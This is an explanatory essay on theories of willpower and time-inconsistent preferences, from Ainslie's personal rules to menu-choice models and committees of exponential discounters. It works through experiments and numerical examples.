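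Ainslie and Monterosso tested bundling on eight rats in 2003. They measured how much immediate sugar water a rat valued as much as a larger amount delayed by three seconds. In one condition, the rats chose on every trial, and in the other, each choice determined what they would get on three trials in a row. All eight were more willing to wait when the choices were bundled, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on culture or instructions. The experimenters did the bundling, though, so the result doesn't show that rats have personal rules.

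In 2010, Andre Hofmeyr, Ainslie and colleagues ran a similar experiment using money with students, half of whom smoked. The smokers became more patient when they had to make the whole series of choices at once, and when the experimenters suggested that the present choice predicted later ones. The non-smokers did not. Ainslie suggests that the non-smokers were already controlling their impulses and had less room to improve. He may be right, but he would also have counted an improvement among them as support, so their result does little to test his theory.

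Ainslie writes that the effects in the human experiments "have not been dramatic". He also describes a less encouraging experiment by the economists Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann. Two hundred adults did long, boring tasks on two occasions a week apart. Each time, they first stated how much they intended to do and guessed how much they would actually do. Before the first task, the experimenters also asked how much they expected to revise their plans after it. People who treat their own behaviour as evidence should expect to learn something from it, but the participants showed little sign of expecting to. Ainslie replies that nobody had told them to control themselves, so they probably didn't think of their plans as resolutions.

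There is therefore good evidence for bundling but little for the self-prediction that is supposed to hold a bundle together outside the laboratory. Ainslie and Monterosso thought self-prediction was probably impossible to study with controlled experiments, and they relied instead on thought experiments such as the smoker and the angel. These are persuasive about what it would make sense to do, but we cannot learn from them how often people refuse a cigarette because of such a prediction.

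### Why interests do not need separate modules

Ainslie rejects the idea that interests are parts of the mind or brain, each with its own goals. He argues against the common ideas that people have a separate faculty of will with its own source of strength, and that different brain centres pursue incompatible goals. He writes that his own model doesn't depend on either idea.

A separate will explains little unless we know what moves it. If Cheever's desire to stay sober is too weak at noon to overcome his desire for whiskey, some other motive must be strengthening it, and the theory has to explain that motive. The psychologists Mark Muraven and Roy Baumeister compared the will to a muscle that tires with use, because people who had completed one unpleasant task did worse on a second. But Muraven later found that expecting an unpleasant task had the same effect, and expecting to use a muscle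 does not tire it. Ainslie adds that more careful repetitions of the original experiments have found a small effect or none.

Samuel McClure and colleagues reported in 2004 that some evolutionarily older parts of the brain respond especially to imminent rewards, which suggested that an impatient system competes with a patient one. But Ainslie cites later work by Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher, among others, in which all the brain areas that evaluate rewards responded to delayed ones and discounted them at the same rate.

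He also points out that the same interest can be on either side of a conflict. Someone planning an ill-advised practical joke has to overcome his wish to stay on good terms with the victim, and in that conflict the joke is the impulse. He also has to keep a straight face to avoid springing the joke too soon, and there the joke is the long-term plan. An addict may likewise plan carefully to protect a supply of drugs. Such cases are hard to fit into economic models that divide a person into a farsighted planner and a short-sighted doer, because the joker would need a different planner and doer for each conflict.

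Finally, Ainslie argues that all rewards must compete on a common scale. In his example, betting on a poker hand and voting for a candidate seem unrelated until someone has to choose between going to the game and going to the polling place. If people can choose between any two activities, something must make those activities comparable. This is a good argument for a common scale at the point of decision, but it does not show that there is only one system before that point. Ainslie (2021), in *Reply to commentaries to willpower with and without effort*, accepts this when he writes that the controversy is "ultimately just over how far downstream" the comparison takes place. So he hasn't ruled out separate systems, but he has shown that interests could exist without them, in a creature with one scale of value and a bowed discount curve.

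### Are interests more than a redescription of the curve?

The philosopher Dion Scott-Kakures, reviewing *Breakdown of Will* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, asked whether hyperbolic discounting explains akrasia (acting against one's better judgement) or merely represents it. The same worry applies to interests. If all we know is that Cheever prefers sobriety at three in the morning and whiskey at noon, we learn nothing more from being told that one interest has given way to another, because the discount curve already shows when his preference switches and how much he would sacrifice in the morning to prevent it.

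Ainslie's theory makes predictions about learning and self-prediction that don't follow from the discount curve alone. Two people with identical curves might behave differently because one has learned to lock up the whiskey and the other has not. A drink at a wedding should do less damage to a drinker who sees it as an exception than to one who sees it as a relapse. But both predictions would also hold for a single evaluator that learned from experience and used its past choices to predict its future ones. "Interest" is then a convenient name for a group of that evaluator's habits. Self-binding would be evidence of competing interests only in the sense that it is evidence of preference reversal, and would not show that the person has parts.

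The theory is also hard to test, because it can fit very different results. Ainslie notes that when adults are studied individually, exponential curves fit the financial preferences of about half of them better than hyperbolic curves do. Because children and animals discount hyperbolically, he infers that these adults once did too and learned to compensate. This is plausible, but it means that adults with either curve fit the theory, so we would need independent evidence that those with exponential curves are following rules. Ainslie also accepts that his model cannot predict a unique choice from a person's incentives, because the choice depends partly on what the person takes it to mean.

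Scott-Kakures also objected that a reversal of preferences seems to leave out akrasia as many philosophers understand it, which is a conflict at one time. Their drinker believes that abstaining would be better even as he reaches for the bottle, whereas Cheever at noon simply prefers whiskey. Ainslie answers in the book that the belief is itself a weak personal rule, which adds some incentive to abstain but not enough. His later work makes this clearer. At noon, Cheever prefers to drink if he considers today's drink by itself, but prefers to abstain if he considers it as one of a long series. Because he can see the drink both ways at the same moment, an agent with only one scale of value and no separate drives can experience something very like conflict at one time.

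The philosopher Michael Bratman raised a more serious difficulty, which Scott-Kakures thinks still stands. If I abstained yesterday, I may predict that I will abstain today, but a prediction is not a reason to do it. When I deliberate, I am supposed to decide what to do, not guess what I will do. Ainslie can reply that the prediction changes what is at stake, because only someone who expects to stay sober has a sober future to lose by drinking today. This seems right, but it works only if a lapse would make later lapses more likely. If today's choice merely reveals how strong Cheever's habit already is, abstaining would be a good sign for his future but would not improve it.

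Ainslie used a game played by a roomful of people to try to show that the bargaining makes sense. Each in turn chose either a dollar for himself or ten cents for everyone. Taking the dollar gets a player 90 cents more, so choosing the ten cents pays only if it leads at least ten later players to do the same. In a commentary on his 2021 article, Sam Maglio and Hal Hershfield objected that later selves can't punish earlier ones, so the bargaining is not a true repeated prisoner's dilemma. Ainslie agrees, but says that the players in his game needed only to form expectations about those who came after them. The game supports that reply, though its players were different people, who could not have shared a habit as Cheever's earlier and later selves do.

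Other commentators on the 2021 article doubted that the discount curve is the main source of the conflict. Monterosso, a longtime collaborator of Ainslie's, argued that a person's present state matters too. For example, two heroin users might each be able to order a delivery that will arrive in an hour. One is in withdrawal now, and the other is comfortable but knows that she will be in withdrawal by then. In Ainslie's model, they should be equally motivated to order, because the drug will be equally rewarding when it arrives. Monterosso thought it likely that the one already in withdrawal would want it more. If so, people's preferences could reverse even if their discount curves were exponential. Ainslie largely accepted that arousal has such effects, and mentioned evidence that sexual arousal makes people more impatient for money. Monterosso thought that personal rules could still work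 in such cases if a person's goals in the different states overlapped enough to allow bargaining, but that they would fail for Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, who have no shared goal.

Ross (2021), in *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*, suggested that much of what looks like impatience is a response to uncertainty. A bee that feeds at a nearby flower instead of flying to a richer patch may be doing so because a predatory wasp could be waiting at the patch. Ainslie replies that animals discount hyperbolically even in repeated trials with delays of a few seconds, and that people do so even when told that hypothetical rewards are certain. He adds that risk alone would not make preferences reverse unless it also reduced value along a bowed curve. This is correct for a constant risk. If there is a 10% chance each day that a reward will disappear, its expected value falls by the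 same proportion every day, which is exponential discounting.

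## Would drives active at the same time bind differently?

An agent with two drives active at once may pay to remove a temptation that it expects to resist, whereas an agent whose only problem is preference reversal should have no reason to. Economists have modelled and tested this difference, but a record of who paid is not enough to test for it.

### Selves that take turns and selves that coexist

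Talk of a divided self often describes selves that take turns. In *The intimate contest for self-command*, the economist Schelling (1980) recalled that as a boy he wanted to toughen himself for Antarctic exploration, so he went to bed with one blanket too few. He woke in the night, too cold to fetch the blanket, and resolved to put it back the next day. But at bedtime he was warm again and dreaming of Antarctica, and he left the blanket off. Schelling writes of a warm boy and a cold boy, who never met. He remarks that the willing spirit and the weak flesh "frequently alternate rather than coincide".

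*Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) describes a hotel guest who asks for a room without a television, and would even pay extra for it, because he knows he will want to watch the late film. Schelling claims only that people act "as if" two selves were alternately in command, and declines to say whether the selves are real. The guest could be a single evaluator whose preferences reverse. He pays because he expects to watch the film, and if he expected to leave the television off, we would need another explanation for his payment.

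Schelling doubted that impatience alone could explain, for example, why someone would furiously scratch his hives, knowing that he will soon itch more. That person would have to discount the future by 100% per hour or per minute, which compounds to an absurd annual rate. But this objection applies to exponential discounting, not to hyperbolic discounting.

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, the economists Thaler and Shefrin (1981) model a person at any point in time as both a farsighted planner and a myopic doer, who conflict much as a firm's owners and managers do. In an earlier version with the same title, Shefrin and Thaler (1977) objected that Strotz's model left out control. Strotz's agent can tie its own hands in advance but, unlike the planner, cannot restrain itself when temptation arises. According to Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, Thaler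 and Shefrin's model has one planner for the whole of a person's life and a new doer at every moment. The planner can change what the current doer wants, at a cost that represents things like rewards, punishments and rules.

In an article for Chicago Booth, Thaler uses the model to explain why his dinner guests were happy when he took away a bowl of cashews. They may have expected to finish the bowl and spoil their dinner, or they may have expected to stop in time and been glad not to have to keep restraining themselves.

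Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, made the idea more precise. In their model, a patient long-run self shares a body with a succession of short-run selves, which enjoy today's pleasures just as much as it does but don't care about the future. Before each short-run self acts, the long-run self can change what that self wants, but doing so makes both of them worse off. The short-run self doesn't care about decisions that affect only later options, so the long-run self can get its way on those with almost no loss to either. In the model, someone who decides at the bank how much cash to carry will therefore save as much as a person with no self-control problem.

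Fudenberg and Levine proved that this game between selves has the same solution as the problem of a single agent who maximises long-run benefit minus a penalty for each act of restraint. They accept that the model could describe a single self with two interacting subsystems. We could therefore describe all the behaviour it predicts without mentioning two selves, provided we kept the penalty. *Timing and Self‐Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2012) found that inserting periods in which nobody decided anything changed the model's predictions too much. The problem disappears if the short-run self cares at least a little about what comes next.

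### How a tempting option lowers the value of a menu

The cost of restraint is also central to Gul and Pesendorfer's model of the diner who chooses a restaurant in the morning and a dish at noon. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, explain it using two functions. The commitment value u(x) is what option x is worth to her if it is the only thing on the menu, and the temptation value v(x) is how strongly it tempts her. The value of a menu A is

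U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y can each be any option in A. At noon she orders whatever has the highest u + v, which is a compromise between her two rankings. Her self-control cost is the difference in v between the most tempting dish on the menu and the one she orders.

Suppose the vegetarian dish (a) has a commitment value of 10 and a temptation value of 1, while the hamburger (b) has a commitment value of 4 and a temptation value of 5. The three possible menus are then worth:

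- vegetarian dish only, {a}: (10 + 1) − 1 = 10
- both dishes, {a, b}: (10 + 1) − 5 = 6
- hamburger only, {b}: (4 + 5) − 5 = 4

At the restaurant with both dishes, she orders the vegetarian one because its score of 11 is higher than the hamburger's 9. But resisting the hamburger lowers her utility by 5 − 1 = 4. So in the morning she would give up to 4 units to eat at the vegetarian restaurant, even though she would order the same dish at either.

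The amount she would give up depends on how tempting the hamburger is:

| Temptation value of the hamburger | What she orders from {a, b} | Value of {a, b} | Most she would pay to remove the hamburger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vegetarian dish | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | Vegetarian dish | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | Vegetarian dish | 6 | 4 |
| 6 | Vegetarian dish | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | Hamburger | 4 | 6 |

She gives in when the temptation value is above 7. Making the hamburger even more tempting then does no further harm, because she is no longer resisting it.

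Gul and Pesendorfer derive the formula from assumptions about how people rank menus. Most of these are standard in economics, but one, called set betweenness, is new. It means that if you like menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu combining the two is no better than A and no worse than B. The idea is that only the most tempting option on a menu does harm. If the most tempting option on the combined menu was already in A, adding B's options to A doesn't make things worse, and if it was in B, adding A's options to B can only help.

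Set betweenness rules out two reactions that seem natural. A diner who doesn't know what she will feel like eating at noon might prefer the combined menu to either of the others. A diner who would feel guilty about ordering a hamburger when she could have had the vegetarian dish might like the combined menu least, since a restaurant that served only hamburgers would give her an excuse.

### Paying to remove a temptation one would resist

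A diner whose preferences merely reverse values a menu by the dish she expects to order. If she expects to order the vegetarian dish, the menu with both dishes is worth 10 to her, and she won't pay anything to remove the hamburger. If she expects to order the hamburger, the menu is worth 4, and she would pay up to 6 to remove it. Menus are valued this way in the standard beta-delta model and in any other model where the agent knows what it will choose and cares only about what it ends up with. If she instead values the combined menu at 6, between the values of the two single-dish menus, that fits a self-control cost but not this kind of preference reversal.

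Both accounts can explain why someone who expects to give in binds herself. Gul and Pesendorfer show that, with finitely many options and no chance involved, their model can reproduce all the behaviour of Strotz's consistent planner by making temptation so strong that the agent always gives in. The evidence that could separate the accounts comes from people who are confident they would resist but still want the temptation removed.

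Such people could also benefit from a limit they would never reach. Gul and Pesendorfer imagine a worker who must pay a small part of her wages into a pension that earns no interest, but saves more than that anyway. If her only problem is preference reversal, the scheme makes her slightly poorer and doesn't restrain her, because she can reduce her other savings. But if cash in hand tempts her, a smaller pay packet tempts her less, and she may be better off under the scheme when interest rates are low.

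Gul and Pesendorfer also consider households that can hold both liquid and illiquid assets. If the households are identical and time-inconsistent, each should hold only one kind, since an illiquid asset doesn't restrain someone who also has spare cash. But people own houses and also have bank accounts, which they count in favour of self-control costs. Like Laibson's figures on illiquid assets, this is weak evidence, because people have other reasons to hold both. In 2002 Gul and Pesendorfer knew of no experimental evidence about self-control in their sense.

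### Toussaert's experiment

Such evidence is hard to collect because people who bind themselves usually don't face the temptation, so nobody finds out whether they would have resisted. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, solved this problem by giving many participants a choice they had asked to avoid. She also needed a temptation they couldn't easily satisfy after leaving the laboratory, so she used gossip.

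The 120 participants at New York University each spent ten minutes writing about an incredible or strange event in their own lives. An assistant picked the most entertaining story, and the experimenter opened the envelope in front of everyone and looked surprised. Participants then learned about a tedious 45-minute task. They had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second and type in the latest number at each of five prompts. Each correct answer earned $2, but anyone who read the story during the task would be paid for only four of the prompts, selected at random.

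Before the task, participants ranked three menus, with ties allowed. One removed the story, another guaranteed that they would see it, and the third let them decide during the task. To replace a lower-ranked menu with a higher-ranked one, some could offer up to 50 cents and others up to ten extra minutes of work.

Toussaert then assigned the menus partly at random. Half the time, participants got the open menu regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, they entered a lottery that gave those who had ranked all three menus differently a 50% chance of getting their first choice, 30% their second and 20% their third. This gave participants a reason to rank the menus honestly, and it gave some people who wanted the story removed a chance to read it.

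She also needed to know what participants expected to do. Paying people for accurate predictions about themselves gives them a reason to make the predictions come true, so she offered $2 for correctly guessing whether someone else with the same ranking would read the story. She also asked participants how likely they were to read it themselves. Excluding those who were unsure, about 90% gave consistent answers to the two questions.

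| Ranking of the menus | What it suggests | Share by ranking alone | Share after payment choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No story, then open choice, then story | Expects to resist at a cost | 35.8% | 23.3% |
| No story, then open choice and story equal | Expects to give in | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| No story and open choice equal, then story | Feels no temptation | 9.2% | 30.0% |
| Open choice first | Wants flexibility | 34.2% | About 17% |

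The last column uses a stricter count, in which participants are classed as indifferent between two menus if they would pay nothing to get the one they ranked higher, and as preferring one if they would pay for it despite ranking the two equally. There are 13 possible rankings, so random answers would put about 7.7% of people in each. Even by the stricter count, three times that share had rankings that fit a self-control cost.

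Of the 43 people who ranked the menus in this way, 42 guessed that someone like them would not read the story. Twenty-seven of the 43 then got the open menu, and one of them read it, compared with 15 of the other 60 participants who got that menu. By the stricter count, one of 16 people read the story, compared with 21% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But on either count, nearly all the people who wanted the story removed, but preferred having a choice to having to see it, resisted it as they had expected to. This is hard to explain if people bind themselves only because they expect to give in.

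Being able to read the story may also have hurt people's performance on the task. About 52% of the people whose menu removed the story answered every prompt correctly, compared with 32% of those who could still read it. The gap was still about 19 percentage points after Toussaert controlled for differences in what people had asked for, but it was then only marginally significant. By three of her four measures, the drop in performance was concentrated among people whose earlier preferences or expectations conflicted with reading the story.

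This finding makes it more believable that resisting the story was a burden, but it also raises the question of what kind. People with the open menu gave about 0.4 fewer correct answers, which would have cost them about 80 cents. A participant who foresaw this had a financial reason to remove the story, just as she would have had a reason to pay to stop drilling next door. Unlike the drilling, the story distracted people because they wanted to read it. But an agent with a single evaluator and limited attention could also be distracted by something it wanted, so the burden of resisting is not direct evidence of a second drive.

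Other features of the experiment limit what we can infer from the percentages. The experiment took less than two hours, which left little time for preferences to reverse, so the 2.5% figure is a poor guide to how many people would reverse their preferences about smoking or saving. The laboratory also had no other distractions that might have weakened people's resolve. Judged by rankings alone, a third of participants put the open choice first, which set betweenness rules out, so the model may describe some people well and others not at all.

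Toussaert points out that if the result holds for stronger temptations, a ban on smoking in public places could help former smokers as well as current ones, by sparing them the effort of abstaining. Counting only how many people quit or relapse would miss this benefit.

### Other ways to get a value of 6

Bénabou and Pycia showed that a contest between a planner and a doer can also explain the value of 6, with no self-control cost in the morning's calculation. In their model, the doer cares only about temptation value, while the planner cares about u + v. Each spends effort to get its way, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort.

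With the same numbers as before, the doer gains 5 − 1 = 4 if the diner orders the hamburger instead of the vegetarian dish. The planner gains 11 − 9 = 2 if she orders the vegetarian dish. In equilibrium, each spends effort in proportion to what it stands to gain, so the doer spends twice as much as the planner and wins with probability 2/3. In the morning, the diner judges the menu by the commitment value of what she is likely to eat:

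1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 4 = 6.

She would give up 4 to avoid the menu, the same amount as in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, and the two amounts match for every value of u and v that makes the hamburger a resistible temptation. But she orders the hamburger two times out of three, while Gul and Pesendorfer's diner always orders the vegetarian dish. When she values the menu in the morning, she counts only the risk of losing, not her effort.

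Bénabou and Pycia thought their result brought Gul and Pesendorfer's model closer to the psychologists' view of a divided self. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner doesn't change her preferences over time, but we still need two rankings to describe her at noon, one for what she orders and another for what tempts her. In Bénabou and Pycia's view, the model therefore replaces a conflict across time with a conflict at one time. Their version can also include cues. If the smell of the grill doubles the effectiveness of the doer's effort, the odds of giving in rise from 2:1 to 4:1, and the value of the menu falls to 5.2.

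In *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, Dekel and Lipman (2012) got the same value without any conflict at noon. Their diner will order whatever she wants most at noon, but in the morning she doesn't know how strong the temptation will be. Suppose she will rank the dishes by v + A × u, where A is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Temptation dominates when A is small. The vegetarian dish will score 1 + 10A and the hamburger 5 + 4A, so she will order the hamburger whenever A is less than 2/3. As before, she has a 2/3 chance of giving in, and the menu is worth 6 in the morning.

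Dekel and Lipman proved that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits an agent that spends no effort on self-control and gives in to temptation at random. So if someone prefers {a} to {a, b} and {a, b} to {b}, we can't tell from that ranking whether they expect to resist temptation with effort or to give in occasionally.

Mixtures of the two are also possible. If p is the chance that the diner gives in and c is the value she loses by resisting, averaged over all occasions, the menu with both dishes is worth 10 − 6p − c. This equals 6 when 6p + c = 4. She might never give in and lose 4 each time, or give in two-thirds of the time and lose nothing by resisting otherwise. She might also give in half the time and lose 2 by resisting on the other occasions, for an average of 1. To find c, we need to know p as well as what she would pay.

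### Measuring what people expect

Dekel and Lipman proposed studying choices between menus together with choices from them. They proved that if two agents rank single options alike and make the same choices from menus, one that finds self-control unpleasant will be more eager to commit than one that gives in to temptation at random. For example, if both always order the vegetarian dish, only the one that finds self-control unpleasant will pay to remove the hamburger from the menu.

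Even this may not be enough, because people decide whether to bind themselves based on what they expect to do, which may be wrong. A diner who pays 4 to remove the hamburger, then resists it when she gets the open menu anyway, might have a self-control cost of 4, or she might have wrongly expected to give in two times out of three. Toussaert asked about beliefs to rule out explanations of this kind.

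Le Yaouanq (2015), in *Anticipating preference reversals*, showed how to measure such expectations from choices. The diner compares the open menu with a lottery that gives her the vegetarian dish with probability κ and the hamburger otherwise. If she is indifferent when κ is 1/3, she values the menu as though she expected to order the vegetarian dish a third of the time. If she actually orders it more often, she looks too pessimistic, but a self-control cost could explain her valuation. If she orders it less often, she was naive, and a self-control cost can't explain why she overvalued the menu, because it would have lowered her valuation.

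Le Yaouanq tried the method on memory, where temptation plays little part. For ten days, participants could win a prize each day by remembering to log in to a website. Beforehand, they compared this arrangement with a lottery that paid out with a fixed probability whether or not they logged in. About 56% overestimated how often they would remember, 29% were about right, and 15% underestimated it. If people are as bad at predicting their own temptations, a researcher who relies on menu choices alone will often be wrong about the reasons for those choices.

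People in Toussaert's experiment mostly predicted their behavior accurately, but the amounts they would pay were so small that occasional lapses could still explain them. The 43 people whose rankings fit a self-control cost would pay 14 cents on average to have the story removed instead of keeping the choice. Reading it would cost them at most $2, so a 7% chance of giving in would justify the payment without any self-control cost. Only one of the 27 who faced the choice gave in, or about 4%, but a sample this small is also consistent with a true rate of 7%. Fifteen of the 43 also described themselves as something other than "very unlikely" to read the story.

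The amounts people offered are better evidence. If they were paying to insure themselves against lapses, those who thought a lapse more likely should have offered more. They did not, and after Toussaert allowed for how interested people were in the story, those more confident of resisting offered slightly more, if anything. Interest made a clearer difference. People who were curious about the story would pay 20 cents on average to have it removed, while those who were not would pay 7. This makes it more likely that they were paying to avoid the effort of resisting, though the comparison rests on 43 people and a few cents each.

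### Signs of a struggle at the moment of choice

Beliefs and later behaviour can distinguish someone who resists temptation with effort from someone who sometimes gives in. They are less useful for telling whether a person who sometimes gives in has two drives. Bénabou and Pycia's diner has a planner and a doer in conflict at noon, while Dekel and Lipman's has a single set of wants that varies from day to day. Both diners value the menu at 6, expect to order the hamburger two times out of three, and do so. When the menu has two dishes, the diners differ only in whether there is a struggle. With three or more, their behaviour could also differ, because the diner with varying wants may choose a dish that neither the planner nor the doer favours.

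Brain imaging offers mixed evidence of a struggle within the agent. *Neural and Behavioral Evidence for an Intrinsic Cost of Self-Control* argues that restraint is costly in itself, and describes a study in which Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned dieters as they chose between foods. When the dieters kept to their diets, a region at the side of the prefrontal cortex was active. Many researchers took this as support for a long-term self overriding a short-term one. A later replication, *Can we have a second helping*, fits that picture less well. It concluded that the results supported either a simple weighing of values or effortless self-control, not two competing systems.

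Researchers can also make resisting harder and see whether people give in more. Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin found that people who had to keep something in memory were more likely to choose chocolate cake over fruit. Fudenberg and Levine explain this by supposing that memory and restraint draw on the same limited resource. They admit that a beta-delta agent could behave the same way if it became more impatient when its mind was busy, though they find this less natural. So we can't tell from the experiment whether the people who chose cake lost a struggle or just wanted cake more.

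Fudenberg and Levine's explanation leads to a more distinctive prediction, that adding an option the agent doesn't take can change its choice among the others. If restraint uses up a limited resource, each further bit of it should be harder than the last. Suppose that broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream have long-run values of 10, 6 and 0, that their immediate appeal is 0, 1 and 3, and that resisting reduces an option's value by the square of the appeal forgone. With only broccoli and yogurt available, broccoli is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and yogurt is worth 6, so the agent chooses broccoli. When ice cream is added, broccoli is worth only 10 − 9 = 1 and yogurt is worth 6 − 4 = 2, so the agent chooses yogurt.

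An agent with a single ranking at the moment of choice would not switch from broccoli to yogurt when ice cream is added, however impatient it was, because the ice cream doesn't change which of the two it prefers. Gul and Pesendorfer's diner would not switch either, because in their formula the effort of resisting rises in proportion to the temptation, so ice cream makes broccoli and yogurt worse by the same amount. A switch to yogurt would therefore be evidence that the effort rises faster than the temptation. But people often move towards the middle option of three even when none of them is tempting, so an experimenter would also have to replace the ice cream with a dish that nobody wants, such as plain boiled turnip, and check that people still choose the broccoli.

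## Can one hyperbolic discounter be told from a committee of steady ones?

A hyperbolic discount curve can come from a committee of evaluators as well as from a single one. Suppose an agent contains several exponential discounters, some patient and some impatient, and acts on the average of their valuations. The agent can then reverse its preferences and bind itself, even though no member ever reverses its own preferences.

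The committee's members disagree with each other at every moment, while a lone hyperbolic discounter has conflict only across time. If the two make the same choices, we can't learn from self-binding which kind of conflict the agent has. Economists call two theories observationally equivalent when they predict the same choices in the data considered, as some of the menu models do.

### How exponential curves average to a hyperbola

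Imagine a committee with a great many members, whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A member with factor δ values one unit of reward, t steps away, at δ^t. The committee's average is the area under δ^t as δ runs from 0 to 1:

∫₀¹ δ^t dδ = 1/(1 + t).

This is exactly the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt) with k = 1. After a few steps, the impatient members value the reward at almost nothing, so nearly all the remaining value comes from the patient members.

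Committees with other mixes of discount rates give other values of k. If each member's curve is e^(−λt), where λ is its discount rate, and the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the average curve is 1/(1 + kt). A pigeon with k = 3 per second would then have a committee made up mostly of very impatient members. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, simulated such committees and got shallower hyperbolas when the members were more patient and steeper ones when they were less patient.

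The result also depends on giving every member the same weight. If we instead scale the members' valuations so that an endless stream of one unit per step is worth the same to each, patient members get less weight and the average becomes 2/((1 + t)(2 + t)). This curve is steeper, but it also flattens with delay, so preferences can still reverse.

### A committee of two

A committee of two is enough. Suppose its members have equal weight and discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 per step, and the committee must choose between 10 units at some point and 13 units one step later.

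| Steps until the 10 units | Average value of 10 units | Average value of 13 units | Committee's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 9.10 | 10 units |
| 1 | 7.00 | 6.89 | 10 units |
| 2 | 5.30 | 5.55 | 13 units |
| 5 | 3.11 | 3.56 | 13 units |
| 10 | 1.75 | 2.04 | 13 units |

The impatient member always prefers the 10 units, because waiting one more step for the 13 units cuts their value to 6.5. The patient member always prefers the 13 units, which are still worth 11.7 to it after the same wait. Yet the committee prefers the 13 units when the rewards are ten steps away and takes the 10 units once they are available.

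The committee's choice reverses because the impatient member's preference weakens faster with delay than the patient member's. When the 10 units are available immediately, the impatient member would lose 3.5 by waiting and the patient one would gain 1.7, so the impatient member prevails. Ten steps earlier, discounting shrinks that loss to about 0.003 and that gain to about 0.59, so the patient member prevails.

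At that point the committee would choose a device that removed the 10 units. The impatient member would oppose this but hardly care. So the committee's self-binding is one member restraining another before the other has much at stake. From outside, it looks the same as a single evaluator protecting its plan from a later change of mind.

### An agent that is unsure how risky it is to wait

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes another reading of this mathematics, which Sozou published in 1998. A constant, known risk of losing a reward produces exponential discounting. An agent that doesn't know the risk should average the exponential curves for each possible risk, weighted by how probable that risk is, and the average can be exactly the paper's hyperbola, 1/(1 + kt). In this reading, the committee's members are hypotheses held by one agent,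 which need not be in conflict with itself.

Such an agent should not reverse its preferences if it learns from experience. Suppose a lender can ask for 10 units on day 10 or 13 units on day 11. She thinks the borrower is equally likely to be a risky kind, with a 50% chance of staying solvent each day, or a safer kind, with a 90% chance. On day 0 her valuations are the same as the committee's, so she prefers 13. If the borrower is still solvent on day 10, she can be 99.7% sure he is the safer kind. The 13 units are then worth about 11.7 to her, so she still prefers to wait.

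If we asked the same lender on day 0 to choose between 10 units immediately and 13 the next day, she would take the 10. Her answers to a questionnaire about different delays would therefore look hyperbolic, even though she would never want to abandon a plan. She has no use for a commitment device, so self-binding is more informative here than a discount curve measured on a single day. Pigeons that bind themselves don't fit this account unless they discount as though waiting were risky but fail to update as the risk passes.

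### Must a committee be inconsistent?

The committee of two follows an example in Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), about a household whose members, Constantine and Patience, have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. Jackson and Yariv proved that the problem arises generally in groups whose members discount exponentially at different rates and consume a common stream of goods. If such a group's ranking of streams is Pareto-efficient, meaning that it follows the members whenever they all agree, it must be either time-inconsistent or dictatorial. A dictatorial ranking depends only on the preferences of one member, or of members who share a discount factor.

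Their proof begins with an older theorem by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent group must itself discount exponentially, with a single factor. Compromising on a factor between the members' own fails. The table shows why, using two members with the extreme factors 0 and 1 and a group factor of 0.5. It adapts an example of Jackson and Yariv's, with three plans that each deliver goods at three successive dates.

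| Plan | Goods at the three dates | Value at factor 0 | Value at factor 0.5 | Value at factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Both members prefer plan B to plan A, the impatient one because it gives more at the first date and the patient one because it gives more in total. But plan A is better at the compromise discount factor of 0.5, so the group would choose it over the plan both members prefer. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a pair of plans whenever the group's discount factor does not match any member's.

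They also ran an experiment in which participants chose payments for other people. To control the recipients' discount factors, they paid in tokens of three colours, which stood for three dates and had different exchange rates for each recipient. About three quarters of the participants were present-biased, meaning that their choices for the group became more impatient when the earlier payment was immediate, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. The inconsistency could not have come from the recipients' assigned preferences, which were exponential. But each participant was one person weighing other people's interests, so behaviour like a committee's doesn't require several evaluators making the decision.

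Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, replied that the theorem assumes the group's preferences do not depend on the calendar date. They distinguish three properties:

- **Time consistency:** a plan that is best today will still be best tomorrow.
- **Stationarity:** on any given day, delaying two options equally does not change their ranking.
- **Time invariance:** the agent ranks possible futures in the same way on every date.

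Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. If a group's members have different discount factors and no member dictates its choices, its preferences cannot be stationary, so they must violate either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency implicitly includes invariance, so under their definition the group cannot be consistent.

A group can keep to its plan if it changes the members' weights over time. At each step, it has to multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. In the committee of two, the impatient member's weight falls from 50% to about 0.3% after ten steps. When the 10 units arrive, the committee values the alternative at about 11.7 and waits. The lender does the same calculation when she revises her beliefs about the borrower.

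In *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Pakhnin (2021) agrees that there is no prior reason to assume a planner uses the same weights on a new date. Millner and Heal give an example in which keeping the weights fixed seems unfair. Twin sisters, Ada and Bertha, inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. By 70, Ada has spent much more of her share than Bertha. A planner who again gave the sisters equal weight would want to transfer some of Bertha's savings to Ada, even though nothing unexpected had happened.

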